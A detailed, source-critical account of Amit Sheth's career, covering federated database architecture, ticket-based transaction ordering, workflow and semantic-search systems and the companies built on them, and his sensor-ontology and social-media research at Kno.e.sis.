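# Amit Sheth's career, from federated databases and the Semantic Web to the AI Institute of South Carolina

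## Industrial research and federated databases, 1985–1994

Amit Sheth is a computer scientist who works on integrating information from separate sources and, more recently, on artificial intelligence that combines neural networks with explicit knowledge. He received his doctorate in 1985 and spent the next nine years in industrial research at Honeywell, Unisys and Bellcore. He then directed the Large Scale Distributed Information Systems (LSDIS) Lab at the University of Georgia from 1994 to 2006 and the Kno.e.sis Center at Wright State University in Ohio from 2007 to 2019. In 2019 he became founding director of the Artificial Intelligence Institute of South Carolina (AIISC). He also founded four companies, three of them based on licensed university research. In 2026 he was a professor at the University of South Carolina and founding director and chief executive of the Indian AI Research Organisation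 (IAIRO), an institute in GIFT City, Gujarat, that began in January of that year.

The main source for Sheth's early years is his own CV, *Professor Amit P. Sheth* (2013). He earned an honours degree in electrical and electronics engineering at the Birla Institute of Technology and Science in Pilani, India, in 1981. He then earned a master's (1983) and a doctorate (1985) in computer and information science at Ohio State University, where he worked as a teaching associate and then a research associate. AI Institute@UofSC's *Dr. Amit Sheth* gives the same degrees and dates, but it is also his own page, so it does little to confirm them.

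Honeywell hired Sheth in 1985 as a principal research scientist at its Computer Sciences Center in Minneapolis. By 1986 he and T. Logar had written an internal memo on controlling simultaneous transactions across databases of different makes, a problem he was still working on eight years later. He moved to the Unisys research centre in Santa Monica in 1987, and in 1989 to Bellcore (Bell Communications Research) in New Jersey, the research company that the regional telephone companies shared after the break-up of AT&T. He stayed at Bellcore until 1994, apart from two months as a visitor at ETH Zurich in 1993. According to his CV, the only source for the figure, he led research contracts worth over four million dollars before moving to Georgia, funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and others.

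Five terms recur throughout Sheth's career. A *schema*, the main subject of his industrial work, is the formal description of what a database holds and how its parts relate; a hospital's schema might declare a table of patients with a column for weight. *Metadata* are data about other data, such as a document's author, subject or format. An *ontology* is a machine-readable statement of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them, for instance that drugs treat diseases. A *knowledge graph* is a large store of named entities and their relations, usually organised by an ontology; it might record that metformin treats type 2 diabetes. Sheth also called it a "populated ontology" in the IEEE Computer Society interview *Educator, Researcher, and Entrepreneur Extraordinaire* (2023). The *Semantic Web* is the project of labelling web content so that programs can use its meaning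 as well as its text.

### Databases with separate owners

*Federated Database Systems for Managing Distributed, Heterogeneous, and Autonomous Databases*, the abstract of a conference tutorial Sheth gave in 1991, concerns organisations that already had several databases and wanted to share data among them without starting again. Each adjective in the title names a different difficulty. Two hospitals' records, for example, are distributed if they sit on different computers in different buildings. They are heterogeneous if one hospital stores patient data in relational tables and gives weights in pounds, while the other uses an older system with a different structure and gives them in kilograms. They are autonomous if each hospital has its own administrators, who answer to nobody at the other.

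Autonomy is the hardest of these to work around. Design autonomy lets owners choose how to structure and name their data, and most heterogeneity comes from many owners making that choice. Communication autonomy lets a system decide whether to answer requests from other systems. Execution autonomy lets it decide when and in what order to run the operations it receives, and association autonomy lets it leave the federation. An organisation could avoid these problems by merging its databases into one, but it would have to rewrite the programs that run on the old ones, and the owners would lose control of their data.

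A federated database is a set of separately run databases that users can query together while each keeps control of its own data. Sheth did not invent the idea. In 1979 Hammer and McLeod argued in *On Database Management System Architecture* that "a loose assembly of semi-independent components" should replace the integrated database. In 1985 McLeod and Dennis Heimbigner developed the proposal into a federation with no central schema, in which each member published a description of the data it would share. By the end of the decade there were many prototypes, and their builders used the same words for different designs. At a 1987 conference in Dallas, Sheth asked when "true" heterogeneous database systems would arrive. He conceded that some existing systems met a minimal definition, but said the field had a long way to go.

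### Five levels of schema

Sheth made his name in the field with a 54-page survey, published in *ACM Computing Surveys* under the title he reused for the tutorial. In it, Sheth and Larson (1990) defined a federated database system as a "collection of cooperating database systems that are autonomous and possibly heterogeneous". They also set out a reference architecture, a general plan in which a reader could place any existing or proposed system. Sheth and James Larson had written together on schema tools since at least 1988.

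Textbooks at the time described a single database at three levels: how the machine stores the data, what the data mean as a whole, and what each group of users sees. Sheth and Larson used five levels for federated databases, because a federation also requires translating between data models, marking off what each owner will share, and combining the shared parts.

| Schema | What it describes | The two hospitals |
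|---|---|---|
| Local | One database in its own data model | Northside has a table PATIENT with a column WT, in pounds; Lakeside has a record ADMISSION with a field MASS, in kilograms |
| Component | The same content in a data model common to the federation | Both become an entity "patient" with a list of attributes |
| Export | The part that a given federation may use, with rules on access | Both hospitals release age, diagnosis and weight, and withhold names |
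| Federated | The export schemas combined, with a note of where the data are | One entity "patient" with weight in kilograms, and a rule for converting Northside's figures |
| External | The view for one group of users or one program | Diabetes researchers see the age and weight of diabetic patients |

Suppose a Northside nurse records a diabetic patient's weight as 198. In the local schema, this is a number with no unit in a column called WT. The component schema represents the column as an attribute of a patient, and the export schema includes the weight but omits the patient's name. The federated schema specifies a conversion rate of 0.4536 kilograms per pound, so the researcher sees a weight of 89.8 kilograms.

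Queries go the other way, from the federation to the individual databases. When a researcher asks for diabetic patients over 85 kilograms, the federation splits the request in two. It sends Lakeside's part with the threshold unchanged. For Northside, the software converts 85 kilograms to 187.4 pounds, rewrites the request in terms of PATIENT and WT, and sends it in the query language that Northside's database uses. It then converts the weights in Northside's results to kilograms and gives the researcher a single list. If the software didn't convert the threshold, the condition "over 85" would match nearly every adult at Northside.

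The main attraction of the scheme is that neither hospital has to change a record or a program. But the conversion rule depends on someone knowing that WT is in pounds, and a schema that declares WT to be a whole number does not record the unit. If Northside weighs patients on admission and Lakeside weighs them at discharge, the federated list will look consistent but be misleading, and no calculation can correct it.

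Larson and several colleagues had already published an article on a "five-schema architecture" for distributed databases in 1982, which the survey cites, and export schemas go back to Heimbigner and McLeod. Sheth and Larson added a single vocabulary that covered designs with and without a central schema, and a method for building one of the popular kinds. Other researchers were working in similar terms almost immediately. The bottom-up method in *Structural Schema Integration* (1991) translates each local schema into the shared modelling language, selects export schemas from the result, and integrates those into one or more federated schemas.

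### Who builds the federated schema

Federations differ most in who combines the data. In a loosely coupled federation, the users do. A researcher looks through the available export schemas, picks the parts she needs and writes her own mapping between them. The hospitals give up very little control, and nobody has to negotiate a common view before work can start. But the researcher has to know which database holds what, and has to find out that WT is in pounds. A colleague with a similar question has to repeat the work and may make different mistakes.

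In a tightly coupled federation, administrators build the federated schema and everyone queries it. Users no longer need to know where the data are or how each hospital stores them, but the administrators need a detailed grasp of every member database and usually have to talk at length with the people who run them. A common data model reduces the translation work, since matching ten databases in pairs takes 45 mappings and matching each to a shared model takes ten. The mappings still need updating when a member database changes. Design autonomy allows Northside to switch from pounds to kilograms, for example, but until the mapping is corrected, the federation will keep multiplying by 0.4536 and report a 90-kilogram patient as weighing 41. This means correcting one mapping in a tightly coupled federation, but possibly dozens in a loosely coupled one, where the people who maintain them may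 not have heard about the change.

In the 1991 tutorial, Sheth described the choice as a matter of degree, with different levels of integration having different consequences for control and autonomy. His earlier work gave him reason to be cautious about tight integration. In 1988 he, Larson and two colleagues had presented a tool to help designers integrate schemas, and a year later a workshop paper he wrote with S. Gala described the relationships between attributes as an obstacle to automating that work. A program can detect that two columns have similar names and ranges of values, but it cannot determine from that alone whether they mean the same thing.

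Products took some years to reach even this point. In *InterViso*, Templeton, Henley and colleagues (1995) reported that vendors could "finally" supply the connections between computers that held data, and named a common data dictionary among the next things needed. In 2003, the standard for SQL, the main language for querying databases, gained an extension for outside data that developers can use to build federations. The general idea therefore entered ordinary database practice, though it is hard to say how much of that was due to the survey.

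### Ordering transactions with tickets

Writing to several databases is harder than reading from them, and it raises a difficulty that the 1990 survey treated as unsolved. Sheth worked on this problem at Bellcore with Dimitrios Georgakopoulos and Marek Rusinkiewicz, who had already built a multidatabase prototype called OMNIBASE together. Their patent, *Method for enforcing the serialization of global multidatabase transactions*, describes their solution. The patent record dates it August 31, 1993, and lists Bellcore as its owner.

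A transaction is a group of reads and writes that a database treats as a unit. It either commits, which makes all its changes permanent, or aborts, which undoes them all. Databases run many transactions at once, and the usual test of correctness is *serializability*, which requires a result that the same transactions could have produced by running one at a time in some order. A federation can fail this test even if each database in it passes on its own.

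The patent's example of three transactions fits the two hospitals if its Greek letters stand for hospital data. G1 and G2 are global transactions, which use data at both hospitals. G1 reads the number of free beds at Northside and writes to Lakeside's transfer list. G2 reads Lakeside's staffing plan and updates the number of free beds at Northside. T1 is a local transaction, one of Lakeside's own programs, which reads the transfer list and then rewrites the staffing plan.

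| Database | What happens, in order | The order this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Northside | G1 reads free beds; G2 writes free beds | G1 before G2 |
| Lakeside | T1 reads transfer list; G1 writes transfer list; G2 reads staffing plan; T1 writes staffing plan | G2 before T1 before G1 |

At Northside, G1 read the bed count before G2 changed it, so G1 must come before G2. At Lakeside, G2 read the staffing plan before T1 changed it, and T1 read the transfer list before G1 changed it, so G1 must come last. No single order satisfies both. Each hospital's database has worked correctly, and the coordinating software cannot detect the conflict, because G1 and G2 touch different items at Lakeside and are linked only by T1, a local transaction it has no record of. Running the global transactions one at a time does not prevent the contradiction, which can still occur if G1 commits at both sites before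 G2 starts but T1 is still running at Lakeside.

In an earlier proposal, from 1988, Calton Pu suggested that each local database report the order it had assigned to its transactions, but ordinary databases do not do this and their owners would have had to modify them. Another earlier scheme tracked which sites each transaction had visited. Sheth and colleagues objected that it provided no way to determine when the record of a finished transaction could safely be deleted, and that keeping records longer as a precaution would reduce the number of transactions that could run at once.

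Their own solution used ordinary reads and writes to reveal the order. Each database stores one extra number, called the ticket. Every global transaction must read the ticket at each database it visits and write it back increased by one. Local transactions ignore it. Because G1 and G2 now both access the ticket at Lakeside, Lakeside's database has to put them in an order, and the coordinator can determine that order from the ticket values they read.

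If G1 draws ticket 5 and G2 draws ticket 6 at Northside, there are two possibilities at Lakeside. If G2 draws 11 and G1 draws 12, the tickets match the order Lakeside has already imposed, and both transactions report that they are ready to commit. The coordinator then compares the ticket numbers, finds that G1 came first at one hospital and G2 at the other, and aborts or restarts one of them. If instead G1 draws 11 and G2 draws 12, the tickets require G1 before G2 at Lakeside, but the reads and writes around T1 require the opposite. Because that contradiction lies within a single database, Lakeside's own system detects it and aborts one of the transactions. In both cases the conflict is detected without exposing either database's internal workings or its local users' activity.

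For this method to work, the local databases must be able to hold a transaction that is ready to commit and wait for instructions. An owner who agrees to this gives up a little execution autonomy.

The ticket method also slows transactions down. Two global transactions that would not otherwise conflict at a given database now conflict over its ticket, and one may have to wait or restart. The delay depends partly on when a transaction takes its ticket, and Sheth and colleagues worked out the best time for the common types of database. A database that uses locks keeps the ticket locked until the transaction commits, so the transaction should take it as late as possible. A database that stamps each transaction with its starting time aborts any transaction that takes its ticket after a younger one has done so, so a transaction should take it at the start. In a database that lets transactions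 run freely and checks for conflicts at the end, no time is best, because a transaction has to restart if another increments the ticket after the first has taken it and before the check.

For some databases, the inventors could drop the ticket. Under what they call a rigorous scheduler, no transaction may read or write an item until every earlier transaction that used it has committed or aborted, so the order of commitment gives the coordinator the information it needs. Georgakopoulos, Rusinkiewicz and Sheth (1994) showed in *Using Tickets to Enforce the Serializability of Multidatabase Transactions* that such systems do not need forced conflicts. They can still deadlock, however. With rigorous schedulers at both hospitals, G1 waits at Lakeside for T1 to finish with the transfer list, T1 waits for G2 to finish with the staffing plan, and G2 waits at Northside for G1 to finish with the bed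 count. Neither hospital has information about the whole cycle, so the patent gives every global transaction a timer, and the coordinator aborts and restarts any that are not ready everywhere when their time runs out. Shortening the timer ends deadlocks sooner but aborts more transactions that are merely slow.

Other researchers later extended tickets to nested transactions, where one transaction contains others, so the idea had some life outside Bellcore.

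### Leaving industry

Sheth joined the University of Georgia as an associate professor in 1994. In the IEEE Computer Society interview almost thirty years later, he said that several results from his three industrial jobs had become successful products, but that he left because of bureaucracy and limits on his independence as a researcher. As an example, he described proposing in the early 1990s to turn a technology his team had developed into a product. The decision went to people with MBAs who, he said, did not understand the potential of the growing web market.

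He did not name the technology. It may have been InfoHarness, a Bellcore platform for searching mixed collections of information, which he described with Shklar, Thatte and others in *The "InfoHarness" Information Integration Platform*. The dates would fit, but that is a guess, and the managers' side of the story is missing. His second reason was that, while still at Bellcore, he had begun to supervise his first doctoral student, with a Rutgers professor as the official supervisor, and found that he liked the work.

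## The LSDIS lab at Georgia and the companies that came from it, 1994–2006

Sheth founded the LSDIS Lab in autumn 1994, soon after he arrived at the University of Georgia. The lab had two themes: finding information by its meaning, whatever words or file formats its owners had chosen, and automating processes that span several departments or organisations. Both involved a problem he had worked on in federated databases, that the systems being connected have separate owners. *Research in Multi-Organizational Processes and Semantic Information Brokering at the LSDIS Lab*, which Sheth, Miller and colleagues wrote around 2001, calls the goal of the first theme an "infocosm", a society in which people can get any information anywhere and in any form they want.

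John Miller and Krys Kochut, colleagues in the computer science department, worked with Sheth on processes, as did Budak Arpinar by the end of the decade. Sheth's main partners in his work on information were Vipul Kashyap, with whom he published a book on information brokering in 2000, and two researchers in Spain, Eduardo Mena and Arantza Illarramendi.

Most of the lab's funding was federal. Sheth's CV, *Professor Amit P. Sheth*, lists $725,000 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology between 1995 and 1999 for automating healthcare processes, with more than $949,000 in matching funds and donations from the university and industry. The Naval Research Laboratory paid about $315,000 for workflow research in 1998–99 and, with the defence contractor ITT, another $200,000 in 2000. A programme of the US intelligence agencies gave over $600,000 to a joint search project with Bellcore,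 and Georgia received $197,030 of that. Boeing, Hewlett-Packard and the research consortium MCC made smaller gifts.

### From a drawing to a running process

Workflow management software passes the steps of an organisation's process between people and programs in the right order. Sheth had started a workflow system, METEOR (Managing End-To-End Operations), at Bellcore, and the Georgia lab rebuilt it. In 1995 he, Georgakopoulos and Mark Hornick published a widely cited survey, *An Overview of Workflow Management*. It reviewed the commercial products of the time and discussed technologies that could extend them to processes that cross separately owned, incompatible systems. One was distributed object technology, which lets programs on different computers call one another and which METEOR later used.

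The university's course-approval system shows how METEOR worked. A designer first draws the process on screen, with a box for each task and arrows for the order. Suppose an instructor fills in a proposal, the head of department signs it, and a college committee reviews it. One arrow leads from the committee to the next office, and another back to the instructor if the committee wants changes. The real process had more than 30 steps. The designer also specifies who performs each task and what data it needs. METEOR kept designs in a repository so that designers could reuse parts of one process in another.

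The software then generates code from the drawing, so a programmer does not have to write the parts that send the form to the committee, wait for an answer and choose which arrow to follow next.

Finally, an engine runs the code, and the lab built two of them. WebWork used ordinary web technology, so a committee member needed only a browser. ORBWork used CORBA, a distributed-object standard that works across programming languages. Neither needed a central program to direct every step, and ORBWork allowed administrators to move a task to another computer while a process was running. A separate tool let them monitor the work in progress.

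Sheth and colleagues report that the course-approval system served more than 130 departments and 3,500 staff and had handled over 6,000 courses by about 2001. They say it began operating in 1998. In *Commercialization*, a history of his products on his own website, Sheth gives 1997 and says about 6,000 courses went through in the first quarter of use. Both course counts can be right only if nearly all the courses went through at the start, which is plausible because Georgia's public universities changed from quarters to semesters in 1998 and had to revise their courses. The lab maintained the system for a year and then handed it to the office of the vice president for academic affairs, which had funded it with about $150,000.

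The lab also claimed that generating code from drawings could save 60 to 90% of the work of developing and deploying such applications. It did not say which projects it had compared or how it had measured the work. The saving can apply only to programming, because somebody still has to find out how 130 departments approve courses and get them to agree on one procedure.

METEOR was also used outside the university. The lab and a Connecticut healthcare foundation built a statewide application for tracking child immunisations, and a version called GeneFlow managed the steps of a genome-sequencing project. Processes that crossed organisations remained difficult. If two hospitals design their workflows separately, each can end up waiting for the other, much as transactions can deadlock in a federation. Sheth and his colleagues thought the available standards for connecting workflows were still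 far from adequate.

### Finding information by meaning

Sheth began InfoHarness at Bellcore in 1993. It searched documents, program code and other files by their metadata, leaving them in place and in their original formats, and could combine results from several indexing programs. Bellcore sold it from 1995 as Adapt/X Harness, and regional telephone companies used it. Sheth calls it his biggest commercial disappointment because he could not persuade Bellcore's managers to aim it at web search instead of telecommunications. This makes InfoHarness a stronger candidate for the unnamed technology in his complaint about managers with MBAs, although the dispute would have been about which market to sell it in, since the managers did turn it into a product.

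OBSERVER, which Sheth built with Mena, Illarramendi and Kashyap, let a user query several collections that used different ontologies. The user writes a query in the terms of one ontology, and the system translates it using a list of synonyms and of broader and narrower terms. Suppose she asks for periodicals, and a second library has no such category. Its 500 publications include 100 periodicals, of which 80 are filed under "journals and magazines" and 20 are newspapers filed elsewhere. Substituting "journals and magazines" returns only those 80, while substituting "publications" returns all 100 periodicals along with 400 other items. OBSERVER chooses between the translations by estimating how much each would miss and how much unwanted material it would return. The system's weak point is that people have to compile the list of terms and keep it up to date.

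InfoQuilt, a later project, let users search several sources at once for relationships between things. The lab's example was whether nuclear tests cause earthquakes. A researcher would define "causes" by limits on time and distance, and the system would search independent records of tests and earthquakes for pairs within those limits. Such a search can find a pattern worth investigating, but earthquakes also follow tests by coincidence, so a match doesn't prove that the test caused the earthquake.

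The lab applied the same idea to web services, which are programs that other programs call over the internet. A service's standard description, written in WSDL, gives the format of its inputs and outputs but not their meaning. Two services may both return a number called "weight", one for a patient and one for a parcel. In 2005 the lab and IBM submitted a proposal called WSDL-S to the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body that sets web standards. WSDL-S let developers attach a concept from an ontology to each part of the description, so that software could tell the two weights apart. In 2007 the W3C adopted a simpler version, SAWSDL, which kept the links to concepts but dropped the terms for a service's required conditions and effects. Such a standard helps only if developers write the annotations and choose compatible ontologies. According to Sheth, the lab's own semantic version of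 METEOR had no commercial applications.

### Infocosm, Taalee, Voquette and Semagix

Sheth founded two of his four companies while at Georgia and the other two, ezDI and Cognovi Labs, while in Ohio. He set up the first, Infocosm, in 1997 with a licence to METEOR. Infocosm released a commercial version of METEOR in 1998 and sold it to Bellcore, MCC and Boeing. Bellcore was his former employer and the other two sponsored the lab, so these sales are weak evidence of demand from customers without existing ties to Sheth or the lab.

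Taalee grew out of VideoAnywhere, an industry-funded project to manage video from a cable set-top box. The lab's prototype ran a single search across television programmes, streaming media on the web and the user's own DVDs. Sheth licensed the technology from the university and founded Taalee with venture capital in August 1999. He served as chairman and chief executive, and took partial sabbaticals in 2000 and 2001. Clemens Bertram, the main contributor to VideoAnywhere, became one of his co-inventors.

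Sheth's CV, *Professor Amit P. Sheth*, dates Voquette's acquisition of Taalee to 2001 and the further merger that produced Semagix to August 2002. His website dates them to 2002 and 2004. Gilbane's *Protege Voquette merger leads to launch of Semagix* (2002) independently supports the CV's date for Semagix. It reported in September 2002 that Voquette, of San Mateo, had merged with the British company Protege in an all-stock deal. Sheth stayed on in technical roles until 2006.

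### How Taalee's search worked

*System and method for creating a semantic web and its applications*, a patent by Sheth, Avant and Bertram, describes Taalee's method in detail. They filed it in August 2000, and it was granted on October 30, 2001, as US 6,311,194. They objected that existing search engines relied on keywords, which have no context, so someone who types "windows instructions" may want help with a computer or with a house.

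The system's main component was the WorldModel, a tree of subjects in which each branch had its own list of attributes. Every item had general attributes, such as a title and a length. Sports items also had players, and golf items had a course and a tournament as well. The WorldModel also specified each attribute's format and how to convert values that arrived in a different one. A separate Knowledgebase held tables of entities, such as cities, teams and players, and relations between them, such as which player plays for which team. In this report's terms, the two formed a small knowledge graph, with the WorldModel as its ontology.

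To add a website, an employee wrote one set of rules for which pages a crawler should read and another for where an extractor should find each attribute on those pages, for example in the first bold text or after a certain picture. The employee chose the attributes from the list for that kind of item, so much of the classification happened at this stage. Writing the rules for a site usually took between five minutes and an hour. This method worked because many sites produced all their pages from one template, but the rules could become useless if the site redesigned its template.

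For example, the extractor might read a page with a baseball clip titled "Chipper Jones homers twice". It finds the length and the location, but no separate fields for the player or the team. A program called the Metabase Agent then completes the record.

| Attribute | As extracted | After enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1:32 | 92 seconds |
| Location | Atlanta | Atlanta, Georgia, United States, North America |
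| Player | Blank | Chipper Jones |
| Team | Blank | Atlanta Braves |

The agent converts the length with a rule from the WorldModel and expands the location from the table of cities. It fills in the player by comparing the words of the title with the table of baseball players. It then gets the team, the Braves, from the "plays for" relation, although the team's name isn't on the page. It stores the record in a database called the metabase.

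A user who wants the clip chooses baseball from the tree of subjects, and the system displays a form with that subject's attributes. If she enters "Atlanta Braves" as the team and "Georgia" as the location, the software first searches for items that match both. It can also search more loosely for items that match either value, or for the same words anywhere in a baseball record. The inventors proposed choosing advertisements in the same way. A basketball fan who searched for Michael Jordan might see an ad for footwear or, if there was none, for Chicago Bulls tickets.

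The strictest kind of search returns exactly the records whose fields match, but those fields can be wrong, so the inventors overstated its accuracy when they called it "100% accurate". If a player changes teams and someone updates the table, the agent may assign an old clip to his new team. The inventors also noted that a person might have to decide which Athens a page meant.

Sheth later said in his IEEE Computer Society interview that Taalee and its successors had combined knowledge-based and statistical AI, and that the patent, papers and talks of 2000–2003 described this combination. The patent's method consists of handwritten rules and lookup tables, so the evidence for the statistical part has to come from the later papers and talks.

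### What became of Semagix

By 2006 Semagix was selling mainly to banks, which used its software to check their customers' identities and backgrounds. The private equity firm Warburg Pincus bought Searchspace, which made software to detect money laundering, and merged it with Semagix to form Fortent. Finextra's *Searchspace and Semagix merge to form Fortent* reported the deal without giving a price. A business directory quoted in ArnoldIT's *Semagix* (2011) dates the acquisition to June 28, 2006. Sheth left at about that time.

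According to *Nice Systems buys Fortent, plans more purchases* (Cohen, 2009), the Israeli company Nice Systems bought Fortent three years later for $73.5 million in cash. It merged Fortent into its subsidiary Actimize. The price also covered Searchspace's business, so it does not show what Semagix was worth.

Sheth says that most of the world's 30 largest financial institutions used Semagix's customer-checking software. American Banker's *Actimize Buying Fortent for $73.5M* reported that Actimize said Fortent served half of the top 30. That figure includes Searchspace's customers, so Semagix's share in 2009 was probably smaller. It may have been larger before the merger, but Sheth is the only source for the claim that it was a majority.

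Taalee's patent passed from Actimize through Intellectual Ventures, a large buyer of patents, to Alto Dynamics in a series of deals. IPWatchdog's *Patent Filings Roundup* (2022) described Alto Dynamics as a vehicle of IP Investments, an Atlanta firm that makes money from patents. In October 2022 Alto Dynamics sued Houzz, a home-design website, over ten patents, including Taalee's (*Complaint for Patent Infringement*, 2022). Taalee's patent had already expired, but an owner can still seek damages for earlier infringement. Patexia's *Alto Dynamics, LLC v. Houzz, Inc* lists the case as settled and dismissed in August 2023. Because the suit covered ten patents, the settlement doesn't indicate the merits of Taalee's.

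### The "first semantic search company"

The IEEE Computer Society credits Sheth with founding the first semantic search company, in 1999, and describes its technology as similar to what Google introduced more than a decade later. Sheth also makes this comparison, saying that Google took until 2012 to decide that search should be semantic.

At least one company, Oingo, was founded before Taalee. In 1999 the technology journalist Rachel Chalmers reported that Gilad Elbaz and Adam Weissman had founded the Los Angeles start-up about a year before. It had 13 or 14 employees, a pending patent and a launch planned for October 7, two months after Sheth founded Taalee. Its product, which it called a meaning-based search engine, used a lexicon of about 250,000 meanings to distinguish the Chicago Bulls from a bull market or the animal. A search for Linux consulting could find a Unix contractor whose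 site contained neither word. Traffick's *Meaning-Based Search Redefines Web Sleuthing* (2000) reports that by August 2000 there was another competitor, SimpliFind, which used WordNet, a database of word meanings from Princeton, as its lexicon.

If semantic search means search by meaning, Taalee was not the first to offer it. Oingo's lexicon related meanings to one another, so Oingo could work out which sense of "bull" a user had in mind. Taalee's Knowledgebase, by contrast, held facts about particular people and places, so Taalee could find a Braves clip on a page that named only a player. Amazon's customers could already search for classical recordings by attributes such as composer or conductor, as the inventors acknowledged, but Taalee offered this kind of search across many unrelated websites and used its stored facts to supply details that the pages left out. It may have been the first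 company to sell that, but nobody seems to have checked this claim against the other start-ups of the period.

Oingo changed its name to Applied Semantics, and Google bought it in 2003. The blog post *Search Based upon Concepts* reports that Google took over the company's patents and used the company's technology in AdSense, which matches advertisements to the content of web pages. So Google was already using semantic technology in its advertising nine years before the date Sheth gives for its move to semantic search.

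Google's Knowledge Graph, launched in 2012, resembles Taalee's system in that both store entities with types, attributes and relations and use them to interpret a query. But Xconomy's *Google Gets A Second Brain, Changing Everything About Search* (2012) traces the Google project to another company, Metaweb, which spun out of Danny Hillis's firm Applied Minds in 2005 and had 12 million entities when Google found it. *A Platform for Scalable, Collaborative, Structured Information Integration*, by Bollacker, Tufts and colleagues, describes Metaweb's database, Freebase, as a public resource that its users created and edited together, whereas Taalee's inventors called their metabase "unique and proprietary".

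Patent citations are the only documentary link between the two. The record for the patent by Sheth and colleagues lists 482 later patents and applications that cite it, including Hillis's "Meta-Web" application, a Metaweb patent called "Knowledge web" and a Google patent on merging entries in a database of facts. A patent examiner added the citations for the Hillis application and the Google patent, so they are not evidence that the inventors had read Taalee's patent. The "Knowledge web" citation is not marked as an examiner's and may have come from Metaweb, but that patent claims a priority date of April 2001, months before Taalee's patent became public. Hillis could have heard of Sheth's work another way, since Sheth gave a keynote about it in 2000, but there is no evidence that he did.

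## The Kno.e.sis Center at Wright State and the four fellowships, 2007–2019

Sheth moved to Wright State University, near Dayton, in 2007, the year after he left Semagix. He held the LexisNexis Ohio Eminent Scholar chair, part of a state programme to attract established researchers to Ohio's universities. The chair was named after LexisNexis, a legal information company with a large office near Dayton. The Kno.e.sis Center also opened in 2007, with Sheth as its director. According to Sheth's *Recognition & Awards*, the governor and the chancellor of the state's board of regents recognised it as a Center of Excellence on February 19, 2010. The center had 75 researchers, including 15 faculty members from the university's colleges of computing, science and medicine, according to Wright State University's *Wright State professor Amit Sheth elected a Fellow* (2018).

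The centre's largest grants came from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), headquartered nearby, made smaller ones. Sheth gives the amounts below in *Project History*.

| Project | Funder and dates | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster response, with Ohio State University | NSF, 2015–2019 | $2,000,000, of which $787,500 for Wright State |
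| Detecting harassment on social media | NSF, 2015–2018 | $925,104 |
| Tracking cannabis use through Twitter and web forums | NIH, 2014–2017 | $1,689,019 |
| Signs of depression in online behaviour, with Cornell | NIH, 2016–2019 | $2,195,362, of which $505,602 for Wright State |
| Monitoring asthma with sensors and a phone | NIH, 2016–2019 | $991,804 |
| Sharing data on materials | AFRL, 2013–2015 | $309,028 |

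Krishnaprasad Thirunarayan, a computer scientist listed in the grants as "Prasad", worked on all six. Valerie Shalin, a psychologist, was a co-investigator on the two NSF projects, and the epidemiologist Raminta Daniulaityte co-led the cannabis study. Pascal Hitzler worked with Sheth on a smaller NSF project about searching across public datasets. Wright State credits Sheth with more than $27 million in competitive grants as a principal investigator. If that sum counts joint grants in full, much of the money went to other institutions, since Wright State received only $1.3 million of the $4.2 million for the disaster response and depression projects.

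Sheth left in 2019 to found AIISC, and part of his team moved to South Carolina too. The centre's wiki is now on AIISC's website, but it is unclear whether the centre continued at Wright State.

### The Semantic Sensor Web

A sensor may transmit only a number, which is of little use to anyone who doesn't know what the sensor measures, where it is or which unit it uses. *Semantic Sensor Web* (2008), an article by Sheth, Sahoo and Sheth's student Cory Henson, proposed labelling readings with terms from ontologies. The labels give the time, place and theme (what the sensor measures).

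Suppose that two agencies have instruments beside Interstate 75 in Dayton, and a traffic service wants to warn drivers about ice.

| | First agency | Second agency |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reading | 28 | 0.04 |
| Time | 6:10 am | 6:15 am |
| Place | Interstate 75, mile 54 | Interstate 75, mile 54 |
| Theme | Temperature of the road surface, in Fahrenheit | Rain in the past hour, in inches |

A rule might classify a road as icy if its surface is at or below 0°C and rain has fallen there within the past hour. The software uses the time and place labels to match the two readings. It converts 28°F to −2.2°C, confirms that both conditions hold, and stores a new statement that the road at mile 54 is icy at 6:15 am. This statement has its own time, place and theme, so a driver's phone can search for icy roads in the county without any information about thermometers or rain gauges.

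Kno.e.sis built demonstrations of this approach. The Knoesis wiki's *Semantic Sensor Web (SSW)* describes one that inferred blizzards and rainstorms from live weather readings, as well as a public dataset covering more than 20,000 weather stations. The group extended an existing Open Geospatial Consortium (OGC) standard for publishing sensor data, so agencies already using it could have kept their format.

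The method can still give the wrong answer. Salt can keep a road wet at −2°C, and a rule that leaves out salt will wrongly predict ice. A faulty thermometer will also cause errors, so the group developed a way to score each weather station's reliability. Another line of work let a program choose what to measure next. If poor visibility could mean fog or a blizzard, for example, a wind reading may be enough to tell which.

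Several sensor ontologies already existed by 2009, so the W3C ran an incubator group from March 4, 2009 to June 28, 2011 to produce a common one. The W3C names Laurent Lefort, Sheth and Kerry Taylor as co-chairs. Its *Semantic Sensor Network Ontology* sets out the result, which covers sensors and their capabilities, the systems they belong to, and their observations. The 2012 journal article about the ontology has 22 authors, including Sheth. The group's final report lists Henson, but not Sheth, as an author.

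A later W3C working group revised the incubator group's ontology, which was not a standard, and the W3C published the new version as a Recommendation, its term for a finished standard, on October 19, 2017. Dublin Core, an organisation that maintains metadata standards, describes it as a joint W3C and OGC standard and one of the most widely adopted ontologies for connected devices and environmental monitoring. Its small core, SOSA, can be used by itself, according to StandICT.eu's *W3C Semantic Sensor Network Ontology*. The ontology may be the most widely used work that Kno.e.sis contributed to, though many other institutions also contributed.

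### Twitris

Sheth treated people who post on social media as sensors, an idea he called citizen sensing. He traces it to the terrorist attacks on Mumbai in November 2008. In an interview for New Tech Post's *twitris* (2012), he recalled that news was reaching social media before it reached the traditional media, along with links to pictures, maps and articles. He and his students began collecting the posts, and the first version of Twitris followed in 2009.

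Twitris gathers posts about an event and sorts them by time and place, using the location attached to a post or the one in its author's profile. It then picks out the topics that stand out in each place on each day. Later versions also analysed who was talking to whom, and classified the posts' sentiment as positive, negative or neutral and their emotion more finely, into categories such as joy, anger and sadness. During a flood, an official could click on a county and a date, see the main topics there, and open the posts they came from alongside news reports and Wikipedia pages.

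*On Using Synthetic Social Media Stimuli in an Emergency Preparedness Functional Exercise* (2015) recommends Twitris for emergency services, but the exercise tested a simpler tool. The exercise is stronger evidence for monitoring social media in an emergency than for using Twitris itself.

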